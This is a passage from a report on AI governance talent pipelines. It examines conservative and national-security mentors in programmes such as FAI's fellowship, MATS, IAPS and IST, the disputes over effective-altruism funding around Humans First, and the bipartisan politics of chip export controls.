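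Later cohorts have had 20 fellows each and lasted eight weeks. The fellowship is part-time, and most fellows keep their jobs. In a typical week, they spend 90 minutes at a lunch or dinner session and up to an hour on reading. They also occasionally work on a short memo and attend one weekend retreat. FAI covers the costs and offers a $1,500 stipend, which government employees may need their ethics office's permission to accept. Apart from the retreat, the course takes about 16 to 24 hours in total, less than a MATS fellow works in one week.

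The curriculum has six parts: the basics of AI, national security, energy, competition with China, the labour market, and "Safety & Family", which covers AI's effects on children and family life. Loss of human control over advanced AI has no session of its own, though it could easily come up under national security.

Each cohort hears from ten or more speakers. The Foundation for American Innovation names four:

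- **Samuel Hammond**, FAI's chief economist.
- **Shyam Sankar**, the Palantir executive whom Geoffrey Miller berated at the National Conservatism conference.
- **Alexei Bulazel**, the senior director for cyber at the National Security Council.
- **Tim Fist**, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank.

Fellows therefore get to meet a serving White House official, which few programmes can offer. But none of the four is known for Miller's kind of hostility to the AI industry.

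Each fellow also has an assigned mentor, who gives career advice and guides the fellow's work on a two-page memo on a topic the fellow chooses. Fellows present their projects in the second half of the course. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* describes the mentors only as "experienced tech policy professionals". FAI asks for conservative fellows, but it does not say that the mentors will be conservative, name them, or say how often they meet fellows.

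For the winter 2027 cohort, FAI renamed the programme the Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship, in line with the Trump administration's term for AI. The new name leaves out "conservative", though FAI still says the fellowship is for conservative policy professionals.

FAI has published the names and job titles of 38 people from the first two cohorts. Fifteen worked in Congress, 12 at think tanks, advocacy groups or a university, seven for federal agencies, the White House or a national commission, three in industry, and one for Maryland's legislature. The nine individual members of Congress who employed alumni are all Republicans. Three more alumni worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs.

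These titles probably show the jobs people held when they took the course, rather than jobs they took afterwards. Emerson Alden, for example, is listed as a research intern at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), but FAI was calling him a research fellow by summer 2026. FAI does not appear to have published figures on how many alumni changed jobs or moved into AI policy.

The list does show that FAI, unlike most programmes, takes people whom Republican offices already trust and teaches them about AI. MATS, for example, looks for people who already care about AI safety and helps them become useful to policymakers. Twenty hours is not much training, but it may be very useful in an office where nobody else has any.

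### Hammond's stream at MATS

Hammond, a centre-right mentor, has a stream in a programme with EA funding. He previously directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank, and was a graduate fellow at the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets. He has also worked as an economist for the Canadian government.

He meets individually with fellows for one or two hours a week, somewhat more than most governance mentors at MATS. Besides independent auditing, his suggested projects include preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, drafting model laws for regulatory sandboxes (which let companies try out products under relaxed rules), and designing corporate governance that prevents too much concentration of power. Fellows can also propose their own projects.

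According to MATS, Hammond wants fellows who write well, have a basic knowledge of policy and economics, and preferably have some experience in Congress, a think tank or the executive branch. The listed criteria do not include political views.

| | FAI's fellowship | Hammond's stream at MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks, part-time | 10 to 12 weeks, full-time |
| Fellows | Conservative policy professionals | People of any politics who want to work on AI safety |
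| Mentor's time | Not published | 1 to 2 hours a week |
| Main product | Two-page memo | Research or policy project |

One of Hammond's suggested projects is "Conservative / center-right AI talent development and rapid placement". A MATS fellow could spend the programme finding conservatives for jobs in AI policy. If the project worked, it would ease the future shortage of conservative mentors.

A conservative placement project inside an EA-funded programme could also feed suspicion that EA recruits conservatives for political cover. The Bull Moose Project accuses EA of hiring Republicans to look bipartisan and, according to the Washington Examiner, has claimed that the movement retained half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican ties "to provide them cover".

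But the Bull Moose Project's president, Aiden Buzzetti, was in the first cohort of FAI's fellowship, and an FAI director later moderated a panel at the Project's antitrust forum. Such critics seem to care more about FAI's standing among conservatives than about its connections to the AI safety field.

### A separate programme or a mixed one?

A separate programme is easier for conservatives to trust. A legislative aide to Josh Hawley can list FAI's fellowship on a CV without explaining a link to effective altruism. An aide who joined Hammond's stream would have the same mentor, but in a programme that effective altruist donors support. Fellows in a separate programme can also disagree about AI without feeling that they have to defend the political right as a whole.

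Hammond's stream is far more useful to left-leaning newcomers than FAI's fellowship, which is closed to them. The stream may be their only way to meet someone who works regularly with Republican policymakers.

The two designs also give participants different knowledge. FAI's fellows learn about energy, chips and the family, while most MATS governance streams cover topics such as dangerous capabilities and treaty verification. A Republican staffer from FAI and a Democratic staffer from MATS could negotiate the same bill when each had hardly studied the issues that mattered most to the other. Conservative mentors in existing programmes reduce this problem, but one stream can take only a few people.

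Both designs risk capture, in which an outside interest gains too much influence over what a programme teaches. At FAI, the most obvious risk comes from industry. FAI invited Sankar to speak and helped host the launch of his book. Dean Ball, one of its best-known writers on AI, joined OpenAI in 2026 and remained a non-resident fellow at FAI. FAI was also one of three organisations that worked with Anthropic to review how its models handle political conversations.

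Despite these ties, FAI does not always side with the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its court case against the Department of War. It argued that the government must follow a fair process before it excludes any American company from federal contracts on national-security grounds. This was a politically risky position for a conservative think tank to take under Trump, though a critic could attribute it to FAI's links with Anthropic.

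In an existing programme, the more likely problem is that staff choose the conservatives they find most agreeable and stop inviting any who become awkward. Hammond is fairly well protected because FAI employs him. A conservative whose salary came from the host programme would have more reason to keep quiet.

FAI also runs a politically mixed programme, the AI Policy Leadership Network, with Horizon and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. Almost 40 people from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry joined the first cohort in 2026, which met for private dinners in Washington and took a trip to San Francisco. The network seems to offer introductions more than mentoring, but it could still connect people who trained separately, and nobody has to join as a representative of their party.

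A separate programme therefore seems best for staffers who already work in Republican offices and can spare a few hours a week. Newcomers without a position in Washington would probably gain more from conservative mentors in the programmes they already apply to.

### Does the main EA funder avoid conservatives?

Around the time of the 2024 election, a critic on the EA Forum claimed that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". The critic said this was because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with the right. If so, any policy group that depended on his money would have a reason to avoid conservatives.

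The claim is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had already funded FAI. In June 2023 it recommended $552,500 for FAI's research and advocacy on AI safety. It called a second recommendation, of $423,500, an "exit grant", meaning that it did not plan to continue its support. The two grants total $976,000, about a twelfth of what Good Ventures later gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for two years.

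A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team replied to the critic and confirmed a weaker version of the claim. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. The limits were fuzzy and might change, and Open Philanthropy was taking such projects to other donors.

The staff member also acknowledged that most people in AI governance were left of centre and had mostly left-of-centre policy contacts. Open Philanthropy therefore considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent. The staff member said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for this work, but good proposals were scarce. Good Ventures could also fund neutral groups, such as Horizon, that dealt with Republicans.

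The critic doubted that proposals were the problem. Other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, and Open Philanthropy did not know many of the people who could do good work on the right. The critic also predicted that Horizon would risk its funding by becoming publicly associated with Republicans, but not by becoming associated with Democrats. No known case tests this prediction.

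Both explanations could be true. A conservative who expects the largest funder to say no may never write a proposal, and the funder will then see a shortage of proposals. The exchange is about two years old, and Coefficient's budget has since grown a great deal, so the limits may have changed.

FAI has also received $518,000 for general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety work. His giving in 2025 had a separate "Freedom Track" with its own evaluators, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, though a concern for freedom is not necessarily conservative.

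Larger sums have come from foundations that conservatives associate with the left. *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, lists $1.7 million from the Packard Foundation and $350,000 from the Hewlett Foundation, both in 2024, along with the two grants from Open Philanthropy. The article presents this money as a reason to doubt the neutrality of Anthropic's partners.

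Much of the money may have had little to do with AI. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* describes support for modernising Congress and for a podcast about political realignment. It is not publicly clear who pays for the fellowship. FAI could easily disclose this, which would spare its fellows from answering for grants that did not fund their training.

### Humans First

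Humans First is a campaign group and does not run a mentoring programme. But it is the best test so far of whether a project that began in the AI safety field can become credible to the right by recruiting well-known conservatives.

Joe Allen, who used to work on Steve Bannon's *War Room*, began discussing the idea for Humans First in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received more than $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in January 2026. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.) The group launched in March with a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally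 on 6 January 2021.

Humans First came under attack almost immediately. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, David Sacks shared a hostile essay about the group while about 75 people were at one of its meetings in New York. His post had more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

In the essay *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued that EA's donors were Bay Area progressives whom conservatives distrusted, so EA needed "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them". The founders had not publicised their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, and most of the people on the group's early Instagram account worked for organisations close to EA. Schachtel thought the real aim was censorship, and that people who were not conservatives would write and enforce any safety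 standards.

Schachtel was largely right about where the group came from. His claim about censorship is much weaker, because he cited no proposal by Humans First to restrict political speech. At the time, the group was mainly campaigning for politicians to refuse money from AI companies. He also said the organisers had "harvested" the sincere views of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, which concedes that conservatives had reached similar conclusions on their own.

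Allen told NBC that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged" and had worked on the subject for years. The Center for AI Safety replied that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. Kremer later said that she had not known what effective altruism was until a few months earlier, and pointed to her conservative record.

Kremer's record is hard to dispute, but her claim that Humans First was already independent when she joined is only partly convincing. The group was a separate legal entity, but people at the Center for AI Safety had asked others in the field who could lead the group's conservative half, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who now runs an AI safety group, suggested Kremer. The center had also lent Humans First money to get started. By August the group had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was.

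When Humans First relaunched as a conservative group in April, its left wing began to form a separate organisation. Kremer hired several veterans of Trump's campaigns. Allen left over the change because he wanted the movement to stay independent of both parties.

Conservative critics were not satisfied. In June, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* reported that the group used Action Network, organising software for progressive causes, and had staff from the left. The description of the staff came from NBC's report in March, before the relaunch. The software is slightly better evidence, but it could have been left over from the group's bipartisan period. In July, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) repeated the charge on Townhall, another conservative site.

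Some of the critics were political advocates themselves. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, whose founder, Taylor Budowich, told Fox News that the group existed so that Trump would not have to fight for his AI plans alone.

Kremer's later choices suggest that she was not just a front for AI safety donors. *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* (Talcott, 2026) describes how Kremer, who sits on the Republican National Committee, organised a bus tour against data centres through important midterm states. The tour made things harder for Republican candidates. Someone acting only as a front would more likely have avoided an open dispute with Trump, and would probably have chosen a subject closer to catastrophic risk.

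The origins of Humans First mattered little to its ordinary supporters. At a protest in New Jersey in July, Transformer found that most people knew hardly anything about the group beyond its name. Some progressives had worried beforehand that it was too conservative. People voiced suspicion about EA money mainly on X and in private conversations in Washington.

This is awkward for mentoring programmes, because their fellows need to persuade people who work in Washington. Kremer's reputation did not stop people from asking who had set up and paid for Humans First. A programme that recruits a conservative mentor would do better to disclose its donors and the mentor's terms before it announces who the mentor is.

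### Which conservatives?

Kremer and FAI are both on the right but want very different things. Kremer's bus tour against data centres took place in September 2026. Earlier that year, two FAI researchers testified to Wisconsin legislators on how to approve data centres faster, and FAI fellow Emmet Penney published an article called "Data Centers Are Not the Villain".

They also differ on testing. Kremer's group organised the May letter in which Trump allies called for government approval of powerful models before release. Dean Ball has argued that the government should test models for dangerous capabilities through voluntary agreements, without a licensing system like the one for new medicines.

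Even FAI sometimes opposes Republican proposals. Hammond and a colleague called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act "a disaster", though Hammond had earlier described the White House's AI framework as "real progress". A fellow who knew only that Hammond was on the right would have struggled to predict either opinion.

Some free-market conservatives regard Kremer as a radical. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of the pro-AI group Leading the Future, compared her to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. Republican voters may be closer to her views than to his. In a 2025 Pew poll that Transformer cites, 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 51 percent of Democrats. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 77 percent of Republicans wanted guardrails on it.

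A newcomer writing about data centres for a Republican senator could learn from Hammond why faster permits might help the economy. They would also need someone from Kremer's side to explain why the senator's voters are protesting. A programme with room for only one conservative mentor could at least ask a conservative from another faction to comment on the draft. FAI's alumni would be a good place to look, since they include both an aide to Hawley and an employee of Palantir.

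## Mentors from national-security backgrounds

A former Marine pilot or embassy official has a reputation that doesn't depend on effective altruism (EA) or either political party. People from defence, intelligence and diplomacy could therefore give the network some of the credibility it lacks with Republicans, perhaps without reducing its credibility with Democrats. AI governance programmes have begun to recruit them, but so far mostly as learners.

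### Who mentors and who is learning

The 2026 fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had 28 fellows, ten of them senior. According to the biographies IAPS published, seven of the ten senior fellows had worked in defence, security or diplomacy:

- **US armed forces and Army leadership (3):** Yvette Bourcicot, an Air Force veteran and former senior Army official; Kevin Cutright, a retired Army officer who taught philosophy at West Point; and Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot.
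- **US foreign policy and homeland security (2):** Kristina Kempkey, who worked for the aid agency USAID and the defence and homeland security departments, and Michelle Parker, a former Foreign Service officer.
- **British government (2):** Ben Carroll, who works on national security at the UK AI Security Institute, and Calvin Duff, who spent a decade in the Foreign Office.

Counting Gabriela Ramos, an economist and diplomat who held a senior post at UNESCO, would bring the total to eight. The other two are a professor of public management in Texas and a local politician from Potsdam.

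All ten joined as fellows, so they received mentoring rather than giving it. Of the four mentors IAPS features from that year, only Amanda El-Dakhakhni has the label "national security", and her listed jobs were in law, politics and industry, not the armed forces or intelligence.

Several of the senior fellows could soon become mentors, since IAPS draws mentors from its wider network as well as its staff. Kempkey already directs a centre on emerging technology at the Irregular Warfare Initiative. But before joining IAPS, she did research at MATS and Duff was a fellow at GovAI. By the time fellows like them start mentoring, many of their contacts in AI policy may come from the same few programmes.

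Janet Egan, a mentor at MATS, is deputy director of the technology and national security programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Before CNAS, she was a director in the Australian prime minister's department. According to her MATS profile, *Janet Egan*, she offers fellows weekly check-ins and written feedback, plus introductions and career advice if they want them.

The largest group of recruits is at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that runs a course on AI and nuclear policy for mid-career professionals. IST's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 26 members, chosen from more than 100 applicants. Eight work for the US military or the Department of War, six for civilian departments, and six for national laboratories, a nuclear weapons plant or a defence research institute. The other six work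 for NATO, the United Nations, a university, two nonprofits and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy.

Some members brief senior generals, and others help run the secure lines Washington uses to exchange nuclear notifications with other governments. They are in the programme to learn about AI, not to mentor. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funds the programme with a $400,000 grant, according to IST, so most members could later mentor without explaining a link to EA money.

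Of these recruits, only Egan is known to be mentoring AI governance newcomers. The network might be able to call on the others as mentors in a few years.

### Are they conservatives?

A security background suggests conservative politics much more strongly for veterans than for civilians. Exit polls in 2024 found that nearly two-thirds of veterans had voted for Trump, though veterans who apply to an AI safety fellowship may differ from veterans in general. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records with voter registrations and found that about half of career civil servants were Democrats, well above the Republican share.

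The recruits' own careers show little sign of conservatism. None of the American senior fellows at IAPS lists a job with a Republican politician or a conservative think tank. The clearest link to a conservative institution in the cohort is a philosophy student's former job at the American Enterprise Institute.

Egan's career in Australian government doesn't clearly link her to an American party. Some Republicans may see her employer, CNAS, as close to the Democrats because Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who founded it in 2007, both worked at the Pentagon under Clinton and later served under Obama.

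IAPS gives the fellows' posts but not the years they held them, so it takes some inference to work out which presidents they served:

- **Bourcicot** held her senior Army post under Biden.
- **Cutright** almost certainly served presidents of both parties. A full military career lasts at least 20 years, and neither party has held the White House for more than 12 years in a row since 1953.
- **Kempkey** has more than 20 years' experience in security and foreign policy, so the same probably applies to her.
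- **Garcia** was serving in 2025, under Trump.
- **Parker** led work on USAID's digital strategy, which the agency launched under Trump in 2020 and continued under Biden.

Mentors from national-security backgrounds have mostly worked in government service rather than party politics. They can earn trust from both parties because they have had to carry out each party's policies and can describe how an agency works without defending the president they served under. Their former colleagues also tend to stay in government when a new president takes office, so those colleagues last longer as contacts than political appointees do.

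This trust is easy to lose. In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter suggesting that a news story damaging to Joe Biden's son looked like a Russian operation. Many had served under presidents of both parties, but Trump saw them as partisans because of the letter, and he ordered their security clearances revoked on his first day back in office. The survey experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden found a similar loss of trust among Trump's supporters.

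Where someone served can matter too. Trump dismantled USAID in 2025, so experience there may impress a Democratic office and put off a Republican one. A fellow's later work may also outweigh a military record. During her fellowship, Bourcicot supported the implementation of state AI safety laws, which many in the tech right want to override. A tech-right staffer may care more about that work than about her years in the Air Force.

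### The export-control alliance

Security credentials should help most where hawks and AI safety advocates already want the same policy. The best example is export controls on advanced chips. Hawks want to deny the chips to the Chinese military. Many effective altruists share that aim and also worry that Chinese AI research has too few guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner.

The controls have support from both parties in Congress. In June 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a research centre the company reportedly planned in Shanghai. They argued that chip designs exist mainly as knowledge, so staff could leak them without shipping anything (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility*, 2025). They also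 feared that Nvidia would train engineers for its Chinese rivals, and pointed out that former Nvidia employees had founded the Chinese chip company Biren.

The two senators explained their shared letter differently. Banks said no American company should help the Chinese Communist Party catch up in AI. Warren asked whether Nvidia was putting "its bottom line" ahead of American security and prosperity. A newcomer could learn from this that two offices can agree on a request even when they describe it in different terms.

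In July they urged Huang not to meet companies that worked with the Chinese military, and wrote of a "new bipartisan consensus" on the strategic importance of AI hardware (The Hill's *Bipartisan senators press Nvidia CEO over China trip*). They wrote to the commerce secretary in March 2026, after prosecutors charged three men with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. They wanted an investigation into Huang's earlier statement that there was no evidence of chips being diverted (Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026).

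#### The GAIN AI Act

Banks submitted the GAIN AI Act, for himself and Warren, as an amendment to the annual defence bill in September 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). It covered sales of advanced chips to about two dozen countries, including China. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* explains that a company seeking an export licence would have had to certify that American buyers had been given the first chance to buy the chips.

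Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). David Sacks, then at the White House, urged Senate Republicans to drop the bill. The administration feared it would interfere with selling American chips abroad (Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)).

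Nvidia also called the bill's supporters "doomers". Banks could answer this more easily than an AI safety group. He said on Steve Bannon's podcast that nothing was more "America First" than keeping American chips from the country's enemies.

Security specialists disagreed about the GAIN AI Act. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from CSIS, a leading security think tank, opposed it. *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (Fedasiuk, 2025) supported it and called the reported White House lobbying against it a baffling reversal. A mentor's security background is therefore a poor predictor even of their position on chips.

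The Senate passed the defence bill with GAIN in it by 77 votes to 20, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports. Senators voted on the whole bill, so the margin does not show how many wanted GAIN. The House version did not include GAIN, and negotiators left it out of the final text that December. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

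GAIN never became law, but Banks says it supplied the core principles of a January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). His next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the Commerce Department to certify that exports of less advanced AI chips do not reduce American supply, which is close to GAIN's purpose. It would also ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Banks presented this as putting Trump's policy into law, and by December he was calling the bill "SI Overwatch" (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)).

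On 8 December 2026, the House published a final defence bill that included OVERWATCH and two related measures. One would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the other would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a vote could come that week. The Business Times attributes the late momentum largely to anger at Huang, whom senators had questioned days earlier about whether he knowingly helped chips reach China. The scandal probably helped the bills more in those final weeks than any briefing by policy experts.

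#### The fellow in Banks's office

Banks's office hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places more of its congressional fellows with Republicans than with Democrats. The Washington Examiner reports that the office worked on letters with Warren's staff during the fellowship and drafted GAIN afterwards.

The fellow may have influenced the bill, but this timing would fit equally well if the senator already cared about chips and wanted a fellow who understood them, since Horizon's hosts choose their fellows. No public draft, email or account from a colleague appears to show what the fellow worked on. Someone close to Horizon also told the Examiner that Horizon fellows disagree about export controls.

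A draft with the fellow's edits would be better evidence, as would a comparison of what Banks proposed before and after the fellow arrived. Without either, the case does not show that Horizon changed Banks's policy.

### Rivalry with China or cooperation?

Critics of the alliance with hawks fear that mentors from security backgrounds may teach newcomers to see AI mainly as a contest with China, and so to neglect agreements that would make both countries safer. A fellow who spends three months studying how to deny China chips will probably learn little about what Chinese officials might accept in a treaty. Americans with security clearances also have to report close and continuing contacts with foreigners, which could make some mentors reluctant to introduce fellows to Chinese researchers.

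Readers argued about this in the comments on AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment*. One reader pointed out that hawks do make agreements. Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and being tough on China does not rule out every deal with it. But the reader thought a deal would need to clearly serve American interests and include a way to verify compliance, and that proposals appealing to the good of the world would sound naive to both parties in Washington.

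Another reader blamed American hawks for the race and thought China had shown no interest in taking part. A third expected Republicans to be especially unwilling to end an AI race because they are more hawkish than Democrats on China. This reader thought Reagan's example was irrelevant because he had dealt with a Soviet Union that was liberalising and close to collapse.

The point about Soviet decline applies to Reagan's 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but not to the two arms agreements Richard Nixon signed with Leonid Brezhnev in 1972. Nixon was a lifelong anti-communist, and the Soviet Union was not in decline at the time.

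Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019) also found experimental evidence that hawks have an advantage in making peace. They gave Americans hypothetical scenarios about a president's policy towards China. Respondents were more willing to accept conciliation from a president known as a hawk than from one known as a dove. The experiment concerned public opinion of presidents, so it isn't direct evidence about mentors, but it suggests that newcomers who want an AI agreement should learn how to make the case to hawks.

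Hawks can make agreements, but they may not teach newcomers to work on them. The projects on offer are a better guide to what newcomers will work on, and they include both competition and cooperation with China. One of Egan's suggested projects is to study how Chinese developers use American chips through the cloud, and what this means for US "AI dominance". Another is to develop a strategy for cooperation between the United States and China on AI risks, including what should be excluded. Other MATS streams cover verification and coordination between China and the West.

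The national-security field also includes people whose job is to prevent conflict. Some members of IST's cohort develop ways to monitor future arms-control agreements, and others work on nuclear non-proliferation. They would probably teach a newcomer quite different things from a specialist in chip controls. A programme worried about the rivalry framing could recruit more of them and ask every fellow who writes about China to include a page on what a verifiable agreement would require.

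### When the Pentagon attacks effective altruism

A defence background gives mentors limited protection from the network's politics. In September 2026 Pentagon leaders joined the administration's attacks on effective altruism (EA). Some fellowships have EA funding, including the one at IAPS, which Good Ventures funds. A serving officer who lists such a fellowship on a CV may now have to explain it to superiors, even if immediate colleagues care little about it.

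Retired officers are freer to ignore this, but political appointees may be less willing to talk to them. Career staff at the Pentagon have no obvious reason to share their leaders' hostility, so security mentors might still be useful for reaching the staff who do the department's drafting and testing, while losing some access to those who set its policy.

Democrats may also have reservations about the security establishment. In July 2026 they voted against opening debate on the Senate's defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war, according to a report in *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The bill's chip measures had support from both parties, but the bill itself did not yet have enough support.

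Programmes could reduce the problem with EA money by asking retired officers and former diplomats to mentor one or two fellows without pay while keeping their main jobs elsewhere. They could also disclose who funds the programme before the mentors agree. Such a mentor could answer a hostile question from the Pentagon or Congress more easily than one whose salary came from an EA donor.
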